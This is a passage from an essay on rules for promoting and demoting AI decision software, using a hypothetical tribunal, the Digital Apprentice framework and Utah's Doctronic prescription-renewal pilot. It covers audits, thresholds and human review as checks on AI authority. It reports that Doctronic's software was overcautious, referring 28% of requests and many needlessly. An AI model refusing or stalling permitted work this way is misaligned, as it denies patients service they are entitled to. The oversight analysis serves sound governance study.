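| Whether the limit will creep | An outside body checks the evidence and authorises the change | Evidence is missing, or the software has changed since the test |

### From parcels to rent deposits

Suppose a tribunal's software decides missing-parcel claims, and the tribunal wants to use it for rent deposit disputes, where a landlord and a tenant disagree about who damaged the flat. Another 10,000 parcel claims would provide very little evidence of how well the software handles deposit disputes. The tribunal needs to shadow-run the software on deposit disputes, hiding its decision from the tribunal member who decides the case.

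The software has to attempt every deposit dispute, including the messy ones, or the tribunal will learn only how it handles the cases somebody picked for it. The developers also can't change the software during the test, because the earlier results would then come from a different system.

One member's decision is a poor standard for judging the software, because when the two disagree, either could be wrong. If three members decide each of 300 disputes separately, the tribunal needs 600 extra decisions. At two hours each, that is 30 weeks' work for one person. This is a modest amount of work for a change that could affect thousands of tenants, but a tribunal that wants software because it is short of members will struggle to spare them.

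Landlords may behave differently once the software's decisions count, so the tribunal could begin by letting it decide a random tenth of disputes for real. A tribunal member would decide each of these disputes again before any money is paid.

It should audit the parcel claims too. If it does not know its error rate on parcels, it has no working method for finding the rate on deposits. An audit also turns up hard cases mistakenly classed as easy, which are useful for the next test.

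### Scoring cases without an answer key

Deposit disputes often depend on what counts as fair wear and tear, and competent judges will disagree about that. The tribunal can still score the software by treating settled and contested cases differently.

If five judges decide a case separately and all agree, their answer can be treated as correct, and software that departs from it has probably made a mistake. If they split three to two, either result is defensible, so the tribunal shouldn't mark the software wrong for either. It can instead ask reviewers to compare the reasons in the judges' and the software's decisions, presented in the same format and without names. The reviewers should reject any decision that misstates the evidence, ignores a serious argument or applies the wrong rule, whichever side it favors.

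A simpler method is to check whether the software agrees with judges as often as they agree with each other. This is a sensible minimum, but it can hide a bias. Suppose 70% of judges would side with the tenant on a certain question and 30% with the landlord. Two judges chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but software that always sides with the tenant will agree with a random judge 70% of the time. The software would score higher than the judges do, even though it never sides with the landlord, as 30% of them would.

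The tribunal should therefore also record which side the software's decisions favour in contested cases. If the judges' votes divide evenly between landlords and tenants, but the software favours landlords in 70 cases out of 100, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The software's results might still reflect a better reading of the law, but applying that reading to every tenant is a policy decision that somebody should make openly.

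Mercy should be measured separately. Judges on the panel can mark the cases where they would soften the rule and explain why. If they agree on 20 such cases and the software applies the rule strictly in all 20, supporters of a permanent limit would have evidence for one of their claims. If the software softens the rule in all 20, those supporters would have to rely on their other arguments.

### Three hundred cases at 40 a year

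By the rule of three, the tribunal needs about 300 hard cases without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. At 40 such cases a year, that will take seven and a half years, and the software and the law will have changed by then. After one year without an error, the tribunal could say only that the rate is probably below about 7%.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Faultless cases needed | Time at 40 cases a year |
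|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 7½ years |
| 2% | 149 | Nearly 4 years |
| 5% | 59 | 18 months |
| 8% | 36 | 11 months |

A good system will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of deciding 299 cases without an error. The tribunal could allow one error, but would then need 473 cases, or nearly 12 years.

The tribunal could choose a looser limit. If judges get 8% of these cases wrong, a 1% limit would hold a machine to a much stricter standard than judges. But even with an 8% limit, a fair test would be slow. If a system's true error rate is 5%, the tribunal would need about 440 cases to have a four-in-five chance of showing that the rate is below 8%.

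Ten similar tribunals could pool their cases and reach 300 in nine months. A single tribunal could use closed files instead, as the American Arbitration Association did before launching its AI Arbitrator. Seven and a half years of archives would supply 300 cases at once. But the model may have read published decisions in training, and an old file contains only what the parties thought a human would want to see.

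The tribunal could also leave these cases to people. If each case takes a day, 40 cases a year take one member eight weeks. Automation saves the least work when cases are rare, and that is also when evidence for it is hardest to get.

Reporting results separately for each type of case makes the shortage of cases worse. If the 300 cases fall into six types, each type has about 50, and even if the AI makes no mistakes in those 50, the tribunal can conclude only that its error rate for that type is probably below 6%. The tribunal can't test every group, so it should choose beforehand the few that matter most, such as tenants without a lawyer or those who need an interpreter. It should also set a stricter limit for the most serious mistakes, since wrongly withholding a whole deposit does more harm than miscalculating the cost of a carpet.

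### A trigger for moving back

A promotion rule also needs a condition for withdrawing the software's new authority, and the managers who chose the software shouldn't be able to delay the withdrawal. Suppose the tribunal audits 100 random decisions a month and returns all cases to people if reviewers find four or more errors. If the true error rate rises to 5%, the chance that an audit triggers this return is about 74% in the first month and 93% within two.

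The alarm will also sometimes go off by chance. If the true rate stays at 1%, the tribunal has about a one-in-five chance of demoting the software unnecessarily in a year. That seems acceptable, since a false alarm means only that people decide the cases for a while. But the tribunal must still have people who can do so, which means it can't dismiss its members after promoting the software.

### The Digital Apprentice

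Many proposals for staged autonomy leave out the details. For example, *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes that agents gain independence through "demonstrated reliability" but does not specify how much is enough.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) describe a fuller rule for an AI agent that learns how a particular professional works. The agent has a separate level of authority for each skill. It begins by observing. At the second level, it drafts work in isolation, and a person reviews all of it. At the third, a person must approve the agent's work before it takes effect. At the highest level, the agent acts alone under monitoring, and people step in only for exceptions.

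The agent needs only a person's permission to start drafting after it has observed for a set number of sessions. Each later promotion has to meet these conditions:

1. People corrected a smaller share of the latest batch of outputs than of the batch three before it.
2. That share is at or below a fixed limit.
3. If a validated automatic scorer exists, a set proportion of the batch meets its quality standard.
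4. A person explicitly authorises the promotion, and the system records this.

The agent automatically loses a level if people correct too many of its outputs, or if the system is too uncertain about requests unlike those it has seen. To regain the level, it must meet all the conditions again and be authorised again.

Granting an agent authority one skill at a time is a good answer to the problem of transfer, because success in parcel disputes does not give it authority over disputes about rent deposits. But somebody still has to define each skill, and if a tribunal defined one as "deciding consumer disputes", success with parcels could again give the agent authority over rent deposits.

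The rule relies heavily on corrections, and a low correction rate can mean that the reviewer has stopped reading. Weber and Taneja recognise this and recommend occasionally planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The same weakness affects demotion, because people look at fewer outputs at the highest level and so may correct fewer even if quality falls. A random audit would fix this.

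As written, the first condition rules out promoting an agent that never makes a mistake, because its correction rate is zero in both batches and so cannot fall. An easy fix would be to waive the condition once the rate is close to zero.

The proposal leaves the limits and the batch size open. Its experiment tested whether switching techniques could restore quality after requests moved to a new topic, not whether promoted skills stay reliable. Each comparison used 40 to 60 prompts, with a second language model as the judge. One result does support reporting scores separately. On the new topic, the average over six qualities fell only from 0.957 to 0.930 out of 1, but the score for giving the user a clear next step was 0.770.

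### Utah's first 250 renewals

Utah has tried a promotion rule on real patients. In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using AI there to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The software checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

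The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets out three phases of review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, doctors review every decision before a renewal reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they check 5–10% of renewals each month.

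The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the first phase. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the phase used to require 250 prescriptions in total but now requires 250 for each medication group, and the office must still approve the move to the next phase. Counting each group separately is a clear improvement, since performance on 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets is weak evidence of performance on antidepressants.

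A group can still be too broad. The agreement's drug list puts flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, in the same cardiovascular class as common blood pressure tablets. If the new groups follow those classes, 250 renewals could include hardly any for flecainide. The office has since taken that drug off the list.

Even 250 renewals without an error would show only that the true error rate is probably below about 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 mistakes, and the count alone would not distinguish trivial mistakes from dangerous ones.

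### What the doctors found

In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result (TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*). A second doctor then reviewed those cases, and the figure rose to 97% when approval by either doctor was counted.

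Doctronic sought a second opinion when the first doctor hesitated but not when the first doctor agreed, so the second opinion could only raise the figure. Also sending a random sample of approved renewals to a second doctor would show how often the first had been too lenient.

The pilot also lacked a blind comparison. The doctors worked for Doctronic and reviewed the software's recommendations. They relied on the information it had gathered, so they might not have known if it had failed to ask about a new symptom. Utah has started an independent evaluation, which could resolve some of these doubts.

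Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the software as often as with each other. That is a suitable standard for renewals on which careful doctors differ. But the agreement governing the pilot names the agreement rate as a benchmark without setting a minimum, so nobody could say in advance whether 91% would be good enough.

The early safety reports were reassuring. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst (*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*). But the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

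Most of the software's known faults were overcautious. It referred 28% of requests to doctors, who considered 31% of those referrals unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Patients would benefit if the tuning worked, but the first 250 reviews would then be of a more cautious system than the one in use. Utah should at least rerun the old cases after each change, and ideally restart the count of reviews.

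### Stricter rules for later pilots

Utah set numerical thresholds for a second company, Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both have fallen short of the first threshold, though the two pilots may count disagreements differently.

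These limits are useful because a company can fail them, but they allow a higher true disagreement rate than they seem to. The true rate could still be as high as about 3.6% with four disagreements in 250, or about 1.6% with nine in 1,000.

In October 2026 Utah announced pilots that go beyond renewals, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). These pilots could eventually lead to software providing care plans and medicines without human review, according to Vaidya (2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

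The rules for these pilots come closest to a full promotion rule. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. A company can apply to move on only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" (conditions such as pregnancy that must block the software or send the patient to a doctor). A severe adverse event returns the whole platform to full human review.

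The 95% limit is lower than Legion's even though deciding on a new treatment is harder than renewing an old one. This may be reasonable, since doctors probably disagree more about how severe a patient's acne is than about whether to continue a drug that works. Utah would have a better basis for the limit if it first measured how often doctors agree on acne patients.

The acne software also starts under full review, so it gets no authority from the record on renewals. But in July doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic refill, so Utah approved harder kinds of work before its first pilot had shown how the software performs without a doctor's prior approval.

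### Who may authorise the change

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the Doctronic pilot, partly on clinical grounds. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh assessment, and that without one patients might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Utah could test whether this happens by comparing patients who use the software with similar patients at ordinary clinics. The comparison should be with what doctors actually do, because Doctronic argues in its proposal that they often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

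The board also objected that the state had not consulted it, and the state cannot fix that with a high agreement rate. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) described the safeguards, declined to suspend the pilot and invited the board to help review the data. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the board's head, Alan Smith, said members had learned of the programme from the news, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing it was a doctor. The state has since set up a working group with the board, which is a better response to this complaint than more data would have been.

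Utah does meet the requirement that someone other than the company authorises each step. The AI office needs approval from the state's licensing division and can end a pilot at any time. But the law requires the office to foster innovation as well as protect the public. Approval would be more convincing if it came from a body whose only task was to protect the public.

Responsibility is harder to settle, because a lower error rate would make it matter less often without making anyone more answerable. Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name. But in the 2025 agreement, the licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules on professional conduct against doctors merely for being the named prescriber, if they relied on the software and did not deal with the patient directly. Injured patients can still sue, but once doctors stop reviewing each renewal, a prescription may carry the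 name of a doctor who never saw the patient's request and whom the state has agreed not to discipline for that.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework for companies, treats a system's ability as the upper limit on its authority. How much authority the system gets within that limit depends on the possible harm, whether people can reverse it, and how much responsibility the organisation will accept. Because the framework separates ability from permission, it also allows for the objection about legitimacy, which test results cannot resolve.

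Passing the tests should therefore make a system eligible for harder cases without entitling it to them. The tests also cannot determine how many wrong evictions are acceptable in exchange for faster decisions. A legislature has to set that number, and it may reasonably keep the cases with judges even if the system passes.
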